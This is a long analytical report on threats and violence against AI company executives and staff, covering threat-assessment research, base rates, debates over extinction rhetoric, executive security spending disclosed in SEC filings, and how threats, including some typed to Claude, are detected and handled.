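The incidents in the table can only be a small part of what happened, because companies do not publish most threats. Publicity can encourage imitators, show a hostile person what the company has noticed, and scare off recruits. The threat typed into Claude became public because the San Francisco Standard obtained a police report. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that "we have experienced threats to employee safety", but Lin notes that it gave no dates. The company has had round-the-clock security since 2024, which suggests that it was worried well before the first Anthropic incident in the table.

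The list is probably also skewed towards San Francisco, where local reporters follow both companies closely and sometimes obtain police records. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta may have been threatened too, although neither company appears on the list. Threats against individual researchers are even less likely to appear in the news, since a researcher who gets a frightening message may tell only a manager, or nobody. The threat against the family of WiseTech's chief executive shows that the anger extends to companies that don't train frontier models.

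Reporters probably looked harder for such stories after the attack on Altman's home, which may partly explain the cluster of incidents from April onwards. There was probably a real increase as well. Liferaft, which sells threat monitoring, told the Wall Street Journal that digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May. However, Liferaft profits from alarm about threats, and online threats can increase quickly without a similar rise in the number of people prepared to carry one out.

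## How likely is violence, and what separates those who threaten from those who attack?

Very few people who work at AI companies will ever meet someone who has come to hurt them. The risk is clearly higher for the few leaders the public recognizes, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Most available figures count threats, and most people who make threats never attack anyone.

### What the counts measure

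Liferaft reported a sevenfold rise in digital threats against AI executives and data centres from late February to May 2026. That could mean a rise from 10 posts to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. A "digital threat" could be a promise to kill a named person, a joke about guillotines or a copy of somebody else's post. Monitoring firms also tend to add search terms and websites when customers become interested in a subject, which turns up more threats even if people are no angrier.

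The figure is harder to use because it combines executives and data centres. The Soufan Center, a non-profit that studies extremism and has no monitoring service to sell, described its own monitoring of anti-AI posts in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (spring 2026). A small but growing number of comments were violent, and the most common threat was to sabotage a data centre. Much of Liferaft's increase may therefore concern data centres rather than executives.

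Liferaft's comparison starts about six weeks before the firebomb at Altman's home and ends some weeks after it, so it probably includes people cheering the attack or calling for another. Something similar happened after Brian Thompson's death, when Nisos, another firm that sells threat monitoring, found more than 2,200 direct threats against chief executives in five weeks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *How online threats and AI manipulation are endangering corporate executives* (2025). Yet the two consultants who looked for copycat attacks over the following six months counted only a handful of suspected ones.

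This doesn't mean that Liferaft made the number up, but a company that sells monitoring chooses which months to compare and which results to give a newspaper, and it has little reason to publicise a quiet spring. Surveys of security chiefs have a similar problem, because security chiefs have budgets to defend. Allied Universal, which supplies guards, questioned 2,352 of them in 31 countries, and two thirds of those at large American technology companies said the threat of violence to their executives had grown in two years (Cyprus Mail's *US tech executives face rising threats as companies boost security* (2025)). Their opinion still has some value, because they see threats that never reach the news.

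The security firm TorchStone Global counted 462 publicly reported incidents threatening prominent people in 2024, or about 39 a month, nearly the same as the 38 a month in the second half of 2023 (ASIS International's *EP Trends*). The firm would have gained more from announcing a surge, which makes the figure more believable. But most of the targets were celebrities and federal officials, and the count ends before most of the recent anger about AI.

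The Security Executive Council has the best public count of incidents involving business leaders. In the first ten months of 2025, it recorded twice as many incidents as in all of 2024 and about four times as many as in 2023. Incidents motivated by activism grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while those in which someone was hurt or killed grew two and a half times.

Some of the longer-term rise probably comes from better searching. A corporate security team collected the incidents up to 2022, and student analysts then took over, checked the old data and added new cases with the help of AI search tools. Recent events are also easier to find online. Ontic's *Study finds increase in cybersecurity and physical security attacks against executives* describes an earlier study by a large technology company that counted 206 attacks between 2003 and 2021. If that was an early version of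 the same data, as seems likely, about half of the council's 424 incidents took place in the last four years. Better searching probably doesn't explain all of that, but the published figures don't show how much is a real increase.

The council's data suggest that serious violence is rare. About 46% of the incidents took place in the United States, and a third of all incidents ended in death or injury. If the same proportion of American incidents did, there were about 65 such cases in nearly 23 years, or roughly three a year across all American business. The true number is higher, because some assaults never reach the news, but it would have to be many times higher for an ordinary senior executive to face much risk in a given year.

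That average is a poor guide to Altman's risk, since few executives are as famous or as closely identified with a technology that frightens people. There is only one publicly known case in 2026 in which prosecutors say someone tried to kill the head of a frontier AI company. If such attacks happen independently at a steady rate, one in a year is statistically compatible with anything from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. Even that range may overstate the risk, because people started counting in the year of the attack. There is no useful rate for researchers who are not executives.

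### What attackers do beforehand

The Secret Service's study of 83 attackers and would-be attackers changed how American investigators think about threats. In *Assassination in the United States*, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) tried to cover every known case since 1949, 74 incidents in all. They studied the records of each case and interviewed more than 20 of the 83, focusing on what the subjects had thought and done in the days and weeks before each incident.

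None of the assassins and attackers studied by Secret Service researchers had sent a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*. The obvious explanation is that someone who wants to succeed does not warn the guards. Someone who sends a threat may only want to frighten the victim or relieve his own anger. The researchers therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one.

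The study also contradicted the idea that assassins are either political fanatics or madmen. Among those who acted alone, only Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert F. Kennedy, might have had a mainly political motive, according to a summary by Good Authority, a political science site. Several wanted to be famous, and the target's policies hardly matter to someone with that motive. One man chose the vice president because he had read that nobody had tried to assassinate a sitting one, and he hoped that historians might give him a whole chapter (KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011)).

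Mental illness was common but did not explain much by itself. Of the 83, 44% had a history of depression, 43% had a history of delusional ideas, and 21% had heard voices. Only 16 had been treated for mental health problems in the year before. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that every attack came at the end of a process of thinking and action that made sense to the attacker and that other people could often have noticed.

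In *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, Meloy and Amman (2016) searched news reports for cases in which an attacker who was ready to inflict a potentially lethal injury reached a public figure or entered a place where he expected to find one. They found 56 attacks, involving 58 attackers. In the 39 cases with enough information, only two attackers (5%) had threatened the target directly.

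Two cases give good reason not to dismiss threats. Robert Hoskins told Madonna's bodyguard that he would cut her throat, and nine weeks later he came onto her property, where the same bodyguard shot and wounded him. Carl Drega, angry about a tax ruling, repeatedly stood outside a New Hampshire judge's office screaming threats at her. In 1997 he killed two police officers, drove their car to her office and murdered her.

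Meloy and Amman's results differ from the Secret Service's in ways that matter for companies. Only one attacker clearly wanted fame. Anger at a court or government decision was the most common known motive, at 23%, followed by retaliation for something specific, at 21%. In 39% of the incidents the target personally knew the attacker, so a company that watches only for strangers would miss these attackers. The murder of Fahim Saleh, a technology entrepreneur, fits this pattern. According to DomPrep, an emergency management journal, he was killed in his New York home in 2020 by a former assistant who reportedly owed him tens of thousands of dollars.

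The attackers also harmed people who were not their targets. In 11% of Meloy and Amman's cases, they attacked a substitute, such as a bodyguard or relative, usually because that person was easier to reach. In 29%, they injured or killed bystanders. An assistant or receptionist at an AI company may therefore face some danger even if they are not publicly known.

Threat assessors usually look for eight warning behaviours, which Meloy and other researchers drew up from studies of this kind.

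| Warning behaviour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that crowds out work and friends |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause or as the successor to an earlier attacker |
| Novel aggression | An uncharacteristic act of violence, perhaps to find out whether one is capable of it |
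| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling someone other than the target about the plan |
| Last resort | Words or actions suggesting that time has run out and only violence is left |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

There is less evidence for the list than its wide use suggests. Meloy and Amman relied on news reports, which had so little detail that they could measure only direct threats. Meloy and a colleague had earlier found pathway, fixation and identification in most of the cases they checked, but they checked only 18 of the Secret Service's 83.

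A more serious limitation is that these studies begin with people who attacked or came close. To know whether fixation predicts violence, a researcher would also have to know how many fixated people never hurt anyone, and there are surely many. The low share of attackers who made threats could also be misleading. If a man threatens a senator and the police visit him the next day, he may give up and never appear in a study of attacks. Meloy and Amman included only people who were not stopped, so their 5% figure may be low partly because investigating threats prevents some attacks.

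The results also may not apply well to AI companies. About two thirds of the targets in the Secret Service study were government officials or judges, and only two of Meloy and Amman's 58 victims were business leaders. In 2016, Meloy and Amman knew of no systematic research on attacks against corporate leaders. The Security Executive Council has since collected many more corporate cases, but it learned very little about the assailants' mental health or earlier threats.

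The AI cases show why a person with judgement needs to apply the list. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, his weeks of preparation would count as pathway behaviour. According to The Week's *The backlash turns violent* (2026), he had also posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", which looks like identification with Mangione. If Stop AI's members are right about Kirchner, he showed novel aggression when he hit a colleague, and leakage or last resort when he gave up on nonviolence. An assessor would have had good reason beforehand to worry about both men, yet nobody has accused Kirchner of attacking an AI company.

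### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good screening method will flag mostly harmless people when attackers are rare. The following example uses invented numbers that favor the method.

Suppose that 100,000 people post something hostile about AI executives in a year, and that 10 of them would attack someone if nobody intervened. A screening method catches nine of the 10. It also makes few mistakes about everyone else, wrongly flagging only 1%. But 1% of 99,990 is about 1,000, so the security team gets a list of 1,009 names with nine attackers on it:

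9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged are dangerous, though someone who hears that the method is "90% accurate" might expect nine out of 10 to be. If there were only one attacker among the 100,000, the team would have a list of about 1,000 people, at most one of whom would be the attacker.

The list is still useful, because a person on it is about 90 times more likely to be an attacker than a person chosen at random from the original 100,000, whose chance is one in 10,000. The sensible next step is to look more closely at the people on the list. Suppose trained assessors review all 1,009, recognise eight of the nine attackers and clear 95% of the others. That leaves 58 people, of whom eight, or about 14%, are dangerous. A team could follow 58 cases properly. But if each review took two hours, the reviews would take one person about a year of full-time work, and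 the two stages together would have missed two of the 10 attackers.

The example is probably too optimistic in two ways. The second review can help this much only if it uses new information, such as a conversation with the person's family, because assessors who reread the same posts will tend to repeat the first method's mistakes. Also, every attacker in the example posts something hostile, but some real attackers write nothing in public.

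Reducing false alarms usually raises the share of real attackers on the first list more than catching the last attacker does. If the method wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless people instead of 1%, that share would nearly double, to 1.8%. Catching all 10 attackers would raise it only to 1.0%. Security managers may still prefer to catch the tenth, because missing him could get someone killed, while a false alarm wastes a few hours.

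A false alarm can also harm the person on the list. Many of the 1,000 would be protesters, angry customers or people with a dark sense of humour, and a police visit could frighten them or convince them that the company is their enemy. With odds of less than one in 100 that a given person will attack, it is easy to justify a discreet check but not an accusation.

### The argument over who or what is to blame

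After the attack on Altman's home, some people blamed those who warn that AI could kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, had already made that argument in Techdirt after OpenAI's lockdown. She reasoned that if extinction is close, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks small. Most believers only donate or protest, but a vulnerable person in a group that keeps raising the stakes may decide that violence is justified.

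She supported this with quotations. Kirchner said on a podcast in 2024 that criminal records didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead. His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportionate to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI also described OpenAI's work as the attempted murder of every living thing on earth.

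The group replied that it rejected violence completely. "We wish no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence," it wrote. Both Stop AI and PauseAI forbid their members even to joke about violence. John Sherman, who had interviewed Kirchner on the podcast, publicly begged him not to hurt anyone and said that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Sherman later took the episode down.

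Sherman's prediction looks right so far. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and regularly posted on its server, according to the Soufan Center. That group and many others distanced themselves from the attack, but people were blaming "doomers" for it within days. Violence is also a poor way to achieve what the activists want, because killing one executive would not stop the other companies building the same technology. So belief in a high risk of extinction does not by itself justify an attack, even for someone who cares only about results.

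The critics have a stronger case against warnings that call particular people murderers than against warnings that AI may kill everyone. Calling people murderers suggests that stopping them by force would be self-defence. The warning that AI may kill everyone is a claim about a risk that people can debate, and a group can believe it without accusing anyone of murder. When Stop AI accused OpenAI of attempted murder while promising to wish its staff no harm, it relied on every listener to take the promise more seriously than the accusation.

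Warnings of extinction come from inside the labs as well as from activists. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", and the head of the company's alignment science team agreed that AI could kill humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported both statements and noted that critics see such warnings as either hypocrisy or marketing, but also that the labs see unreleased models before anyone else. If insiders sincerely think the danger is real, asking them to stay quiet to protect their executives would keep the public from hearing about a much larger risk.

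Other writers think the industry brought the anger on itself. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that companies used the threat of an apocalypse to sell their products and realised too late that people would resent it. The Observer's *Tech bros beware* (2026) lists some of the predictions, including Dario Amodei's that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That prediction could anger workers who don't believe AI will cause human extinction.

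Most of the hostile posts seem to be about jobs, money and local disputes. The Soufan Center found that people complained most often that AI would concentrate wealth in a few hands, but also about electricity prices and officials who ignored them. On 6 April, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Local officials across the country have received similar threats, according to *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* in Tom's Hardware.

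The motives in known incidents at AI and software companies are just as mixed. The threat to the family of WiseTech's chief executive followed job cuts. At Anthropic, one man accused the company of stealing his work and another wanted a refund. Only the cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama clearly involved fear of extinction. They were also the two most serious, but two cases are too few to show that people who fear extinction are more dangerous than people who have lost their jobs.

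Opinion polls are of limited help in estimating how likely violence is. Nolan cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. But tens of millions of people dislike AI, and almost none of them attack anyone. The poll in which 41% of young Americans found Thompson's killing acceptable is more relevant because it was about violence, but Thompson was a health insurance executive, and people can tell a pollster that a killing was acceptable without being willing to commit one.

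There is some direct evidence that attackers imitate earlier ones. Moreno-Gama's post about Mangione suggests that he saw Mangione as an example to follow, and the Secret Service interviewed at least one man who had studied past assassins. The Security Executive Council noticed that several later incidents and online threats borrowed the language of the Thompson case, though it did not try to measure how many attacks the killing caused. After the attack on Altman's home, the Soufan Center found messages praising the attacker, but far fewer than Mangione had received. Imitation may explain why someone thinks of attacking a chief executive, and perhaps how he goes about it, but he usually also needs a grievance of his own.

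Mental illness probably mattered in Moreno-Gama's case, given the evidence his lawyers have described, but it is a weak explanation for attacks in general. Meloy and Amman found that 36% of the attackers they could assess were delusional at the time. That is far higher than the rate in the general population, but nearly two thirds were not delusional. Mental illness also doesn't explain the choice of victim. A man with psychosis who might have fixed on a film star or a president in 1980 might now choose the head of an AI company because he reads about AI every day.

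The disagreement about rhetoric is about whether it changes who gets attacked or how many people attack. If warnings of extinction mostly give a target to people who would have become violent anyway, softer language would protect AI executives partly by shifting attacks to other famous people. If the warnings draw in people who would otherwise have hurt no one, softer language would prevent some attacks altogether. Both explanations are plausible, and there is not enough public evidence to decide between them. That evidence consists mainly of one man who has not stood trial and another who disappeared without attacking an AI company.

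## What do AI companies spend on protection, and who is covered?

Company boards have to decide how much protection to buy without knowing how likely an attack is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, discloses the result of one such decision. American companies must file this document before they sell shares to the public. The protection costs it reports are for 2025, before the firebomb at Sam Altman's home and the threats against Anthropic that later became public.

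### Anthropic's costs

Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked the amounts against the filing. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It spent $97,055 on private flights for his personal travel, which his security programme requires, and $1,293,629 on protecting his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The total for the two of them is:

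$2,745,874 + $97,055 + $1,293,629 = $4,136,558

The money paid for personal protection, home security and cars with drivers. According to Lin, the board decided that the siblings' families also needed protection.

The chief executive's security was about 15% of his total pay of nearly $18 million. Both news reports pointed out that it cost more than four times his salary of $654,167, but that comparison makes the bill look larger than it is because it leaves out the shares and options that made up most of his pay.

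A security firm studied the risks to both siblings in 2025. Anthropic's board cited the study and growing media attention in concluding that there were "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". Hudson Labs, which sells analysis of company filings, quotes nearly the same phrase from Palantir, a data and defence software company. The similar wording probably has to do with tax. Cleary Gottlieb's *Focus on SEC Executive Compensation Disclosure Obligations in 2025* (2025), a law firm's guide for boards, explains that companies often commission a security study to document a genuine threat and support their tax treatment of the costs. So outsiders can't learn much from the phrase about what Anthropic's board had heard.

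The board may have been worried about spies as well as angry strangers. Anthropic also told investors, without giving details, that it had experienced attempts to obtain confidential information "through physical or digital means".

Anthropic will probably spend more on protection in 2026, because it began providing security for its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, this year. It has not disclosed the cost. It is harder to say whether spending rose in 2025, because the company did not publish a figure for 2024.

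### Meta and the other large companies

Meta spent about $25.1 million on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2025, nearly nine times what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei. Both figures include private flights. Meta paid about $8.5 million directly for Zuckerberg's security, gave him a $14 million allowance for additional protection for himself and his family, and spent roughly $2.6 million on his flights.

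Meta's total was $27.2 million in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Health giants and other S&P 500 companies spent big on executive security*. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that Zuckerberg had less protection, because costs are also lower in a year with fewer private flights or no major work on a home. The allowance is a fixed sum, so it shows how much the company paid him, not what the family bought.

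*Meta spends more guarding Mark Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon* (Smith, 2025) gives 2024 figures for the other large technology companies, drawn partly from a Financial Times analysis. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's.

| Company | Person | Year | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | $25.1 million, with flights | Lin |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | 2024 | $6.8 million | Smith |
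| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | 2024 | $3.5 million | Smith |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2025 | $2.8 million, with flights | Dina |
| Apple | Tim Cook | 2024 | $1.4 million | Smith |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | 2025 | $1.3 million | Dina |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | 2024 | $1.1 million | Smith |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2024 | $0.5 million | Smith |

Anthropic told investors that its measures were comparable to those at other high-profile technology companies, and the table supports this if Meta is excluded. Microsoft is missing from the table because Smith includes it only in a combined total of roughly $20 million for six companies. A famous founder may need guards long after someone else takes over the job. Amazon also paid $1.6 million to protect its former chief executive, Jeff Bezos, more than it paid to protect the current one.

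The table has no figure for OpenAI or for xAI, Musk's AI company. American companies generally have to publish executives' benefits only once they sell shares to the public or prepare to do so. OpenAI clearly pays for some protection, since its security staff confronted the man who allegedly attacked its headquarters in April. Tesla's figure is a poor guide to what xAI might spend, because Musk has his own security company and industry experts told reporters that Tesla pays only a small part of the cost of protecting him.

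### Why the figures are hard to compare

Companies disclose these numbers because of rules about executive pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report what their "named executive officers" receive. These are usually the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers. A company must disclose an officer's perquisites if they total more than $10,000 in a year.

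Security counts as a perquisite unless it is "integrally and directly related" to the executive's work. The SEC adopted this test in 2006 and has interpreted it narrowly. It specifically included security at a home or during personal travel as a perquisite, according to the legal news site National Law Review. A company can't avoid disclosure by showing that the executive is in danger, because the SEC's position, quoted on the legal site JD Supra, is that a personal benefit remains one even when it is provided for security purposes.

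According to Cleary Gottlieb, a company must report the cost of guards on an executive's family holiday and of a secure car for the commute. If the executive's husband comes to a business event, the company must also report the extra cost of protecting him, but not the cost of guarding the executive there. The rule is less clear for a sports event that the company sponsors, where the answer may depend on whether the executive has to be there to hand over a prize.

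Under this rule, paying a guard to walk with Brian Thompson to his investor conference would almost certainly have counted as a business expense, so the protection that might have mattered most to him would not have appeared in the table.

The published figures also leave out office security, which covers far more people. Anthropic's real spending on protection must therefore be well above $4.1 million, but the figures don't show by how much.

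Companies also report only the extra cost of the personal part of an executive's protection. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a team that follows its chief executive everywhere, and 60% of the team's time is for business. The company might report $400,000. It might report less if the guards are on full salaries anyway, arguing that a weekend at home adds little more than overtime. Another company could buy identical protection and report much more because its chief executive travels more for pleasure.

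Some companies classify security spending in unusual ways. Cigna, a health insurer, doesn't report the cost of its executives' personal security separately, because it regards their safety as integral to their jobs. Hudson Labs reports that Palantir spent about $17.2 million in 2025 on the use of an aircraft that its chief executive owns. That includes personal travel under his security programme, but not all of it is security spending. Counting the whole sum as security would put Palantir's spending close to Meta's.

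### The SEC's proposed changes

On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed raising the threshold for reporting perquisites from $10,000 to $150,000 per executive. Most companies would also report on only the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Companies would have more freedom to decide what counts as a perquisite, as long as they decide reasonably and in good faith. A board might then conclude that guards at its chief executive's home are a business cost rather than a perquisite.

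Under the SEC's proposal, companies could report lower values for the benefits they still disclose. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), they could use the value they already calculate for income tax, which for private flights can be much lower than the cost.

The proposal would let Anthropic leave out Daniela Amodei, whose security cost $1.29 million, because a president is neither of the two required officers. Rao's security would stay in the tables if his perquisites passed the threshold. UnitedHealth reported $448,276 of security in 2025 for Tim Noel, who became head of its insurance business after Thompson, his predecessor, was murdered. The company would no longer have to report that spending, so the public could lose information about protection for that position.

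The proposed rules are not yet in effect, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 filings under the existing ones. If the SEC adopted the proposal in 2027, most companies could follow the new rules from 2028 and would have to from 2029. They could still report on more executives than the new rules require, and some investors will probably ask them to.

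### Spending at large companies generally

The best figures on the wider trend come from Equilar, which collects data on executive pay. Chen presents Equilar's study of the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed companies.

| Year | Median cost at companies reporting security perquisites, to the nearest $1,000 | Share of companies reporting them |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $55,000 | 23.6% |
| 2022 | $70,000 | 25.4% |
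| 2023 | $100,000 | 28.0% |
| 2024 | $109,000 | 33.5% |
| 2025 | $130,000 | 37.8% |

The median company's reported security spending more than doubled in four years, but it is still modest. At $60 an hour, an invented but plausible rate, keeping one guard on duty day and night costs $525,600 a year. The median company reported spending a quarter of that, which might pay for a good home alarm system and some guards on personal trips, while Anthropic and Meta are buying quite different protection.

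The figures for 2025 are also incomplete, because Equilar counted only filings up to 7 April 2026. Blackstone, an investment firm, spent the most in that sample, at nearly $13.5 million. Meta, which filed nine days after the cut-off, reported almost twice as much. Later filings could raise or lower the median.

The pay consultancy CAP reports in *Prevalence of CEO Personal Security Perquisites Continues to Rise* (2026) that the increase after Thompson's murder was broadly in line with the earlier rise. The change was abrupt among health insurers, however. Sherwood News reports that most had not mentioned security costs before his death, and that the major ones spent about $3.3 million in 2024 and $3.1 million in 2025.

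Security costs can also jump for reasons unrelated to Thompson's murder. Edison International, a Californian electricity company, reported $94,276 for 2024 and more than $4.5 million for 2025, after two large wildfires as well as the murder. Edison is little known outside California, but its 2025 figure is more than Anthropic spent on the Amodeis. If an AI company became the focus of a local crisis, its costs might rise just as fast.

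### Who is left out

Chief executives are much more likely than other executives to get personal protection. In 2023, just over a quarter of S&P 500 companies disclosed it for their chief executive, and about 13% disclosed it for any other executive, according to Equilar figures cited by Cleary Gottlieb. The gap may have narrowed since. Anthropic now covers three executives, and UnitedHealth covers several.

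Families are better covered than the general survey of security managers might suggest, at least at the largest technology companies. Anthropic's board included family members in its protection, as did Meta's allowance and Nvidia's programme, but these were relatives of chief executives and presidents.

These figures mostly leave out researchers because the SEC's rules cover only executive officers. A researcher can earn more than the chief executive and still not appear. A company may therefore be guarding some of its researchers without having to disclose it. It would also have a good reason to keep this private, since attackers could learn from the names whom the company considers important.

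Ordinary staff are covered by the office's security, plus any help the company offers after a threat like the one in April against the children of Anthropic's employees. A round-the-clock guard costs $525,600 a year, so a company with 1,000 threatened families would pay more than half a billion dollars a year to put a guard outside every home. It can help many more people with cheaper measures, such as removing their addresses from the web, paying for alarms, and lending guards for a few weeks to the families most at risk.

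Small AI firms, nonprofit research groups and universities find it harder to protect their staff. Some employ people who argue about AI in public under their own names and attract the same anger as company executives. Keeping one guard on duty at all hours would cost as much as several researchers' salaries, so an organisation with 20 employees will rarely do it. An academic could hire guards privately, but only the very rich can keep that up for long. No filing would record the spending, and the surveys of large listed companies do not count it.

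Public spending figures are therefore most detailed for a few people who are already well protected. They don't show whether a well-known scientist at a small nonprofit has had even a basic home security check.

### A business cost or a perk?

The business case for protecting a famous chief executive is fairly strong, and it doesn't require a high risk of attack. Suppose that losing the chief executive would cost shareholders $10 billion, a figure invented for the example. Protection costing $2.75 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least:

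$2.75 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0275%, or about 1 in 3,600

If the loss would be $20 million, as it might be at a small company, the same protection would have to lower the risk by almost 14 percentage points. No ordinary executive faces nearly that much danger. The calculation also leaves out most of what matters about a death. A company may lose little money when an engineer is killed, but her family's loss is as great as anyone's, and the company has a duty to protect her from dangers that come with her job.

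Companies have argued to the SEC that executive security is a business need. At the SEC's 2025 round table on executive pay, speakers on all three panels said that security a company requires should not count as a perquisite. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, called this one of the day's most unified moments. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Should SEC Revisit Executive Security Perquisite Disclosure?* argues that the rules put boards in a dilemma, because a board that buys protection must disclose the cost and may anger the advisers who tell shareholders how to vote, while one that buys less to avoid criticism may put someone in danger.

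Having to disclose security spending may well have deterred some boards from approving it, but it can't have deterred many, because the share of companies reporting security rose from under a quarter to well over a third while the current rules were in force.

The critics' suspicion is understandable because much of what keeps an executive safe is also pleasant to have. A private jet keeps a chief executive away from strangers in airports and also spares him the queues. He may keep improvements to his house after he leaves the company. Hudson Labs reports that ServiceNow, a software company, spent $1,891,036 on home security for its chief executive in 2024, including upgrades that an independent security firm recommended. Palantir's arrangement deserves particular attention because the company pays to use a plane that its chief executive owns, although its audit committee reviews the payments.

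Companies have not always disclosed such benefits. In 2023 the SEC settled a case against Greenbrier, a transport company, and some of its executives over undisclosed perks, including personal security.

Both sides could be right about the same programme, since a guard outside the house may be necessary while a holiday flight is mostly a luxury. A single spending total doesn't separate the two. Boards could make the spending easier to judge by hiring an assessor who does not sell guards, and by cutting the programme back when the danger falls. Such cuts are probably rare, since few directors want to be responsible for removing guards shortly before an attack.

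Whether shareholders can see what companies spend on executive security seems more important than whether that spending is called a "perquisite". Meta and Nvidia both say they don't regard their chief executives' security as a personal benefit, but they report the cost anyway. If every company reported it on a separate line from pay, the SEC could stop calling it a perquisite without hiding the spending. The current proposal would instead allow many companies to publish nothing. At least half of those in Equilar's study reported less than $150,000, so they could stop reporting the cost unless an executive's other perquisites took the total over the new threshold.

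### Does executive protection prevent attacks?

Measuring whether protection works is very difficult because attacks are so rare. If 500 chief executives without guards each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked in a year, and guards halved that chance for another 500, the first group would suffer about 10 attacks over 20 years and the second about five. A difference that small could easily be due to luck.

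A real comparison of guarded and unguarded executives would be even harder to interpret. Companies give the most protection to the people who receive the most threats, so guarded executives may suffer more attacks than unguarded ones even if the guards are excellent. When a guard deters an attacker, there is also usually no incident to count.

The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, which can be read in more than one way. The bodyguard who stopped Robert Hoskins on Madonna's property is one of the clearest successes on the public record. Security staff and police also stopped the man with the kerosene at OpenAI's headquarters before he could start a fire. Published accounts of the firebomb at Altman's home don't show whether security measures limited the damage or the bomb was thrown badly. A guard beside Thompson might have noticed the gunman in time, or might have been shot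 too.

Guards can also save a life even when they fail to stop an attack. Secret Service agents surrounded Ronald Reagan when John Hinckley shot him in 1981. One agent pushed the president into his car, which soon took him to hospital, and another was wounded while shielding him. A company that judged its guards only by whether anyone attacked would miss this benefit and might also overlook the danger to the guards.

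Protecting one person may sometimes shift violence to another, since a few of the attackers Meloy and Amman studied settled for a substitute who was easier to reach. If a company guards its chief executive but does not protect the assistant or the receptionist, some of his risk could shift to them. It is unclear how large this effect is for companies.

It's still reasonable to believe that guards help, because most known attackers came directly up to the target. We can only guess how much they help, or when another million dollars stops making a difference. Meta spends nearly nine times as much as Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that Zuckerberg is proportionally safer.

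Security spending probably does the most good when it goes to the people in the most danger. A guard who halves a 1 in 100 risk prevents 10 times as much harm as one who halves a 1 in 1,000 risk, at the same hourly rate. So, provided someone notices credible threats in time, a company might protect its people better by keeping some guards available for whoever is threatened, including a researcher or a receptionist, than by adding those guards to the chief executive's permanent team.

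## How are threats detected and stopped, and what does the monitoring cost?

A company can provide guards for a threatened researcher only if it knows about the threat, and the first person to learn of it is often outside the security team. A receptionist may hear it from a visitor, or a support agent may find it in a refund request. Sometimes people outside the company report it, as Stop AI did when it warned companies about a former member.

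### From the first report to an outcome

The security team first sorts reports by urgency. An analyst saves the exact words, tries to identify and locate the writer, and checks for a history of violence. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relies on police records reviewed by the San Francisco Standard, describes the case of the customer who wrote in June that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. The customer lived in Oklahoma. A security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence, and told police that he believed the threat. He also noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma.

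This man's violent record makes an attack more likely, but having to travel more than a thousand miles over a refund makes one less likely. Distance is only weak reassurance, since prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama drove from Texas to San Francisco.

If a report is worrying, the company can warn the person threatened, add guards, or ask someone to speak to the writer or his family. It can also call the police, but then it has little control over what happens.

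Police often begin by visiting the person who made the threat. On 24 November 2026 a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by an answer from Claude, typed that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They identified him partly through his IP address and went to his flat on 2 December, with a special unit standing by. They found no explosives, and he said he had been angry and was swearing as a joke. The officers judged him harmless and closed the case on the spot, according to Kim (2026), writing in Korean for the news site iNews24. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) calls the same visit a raid. The police arrived eight days after the message, which might well have been too late if he had meant it.

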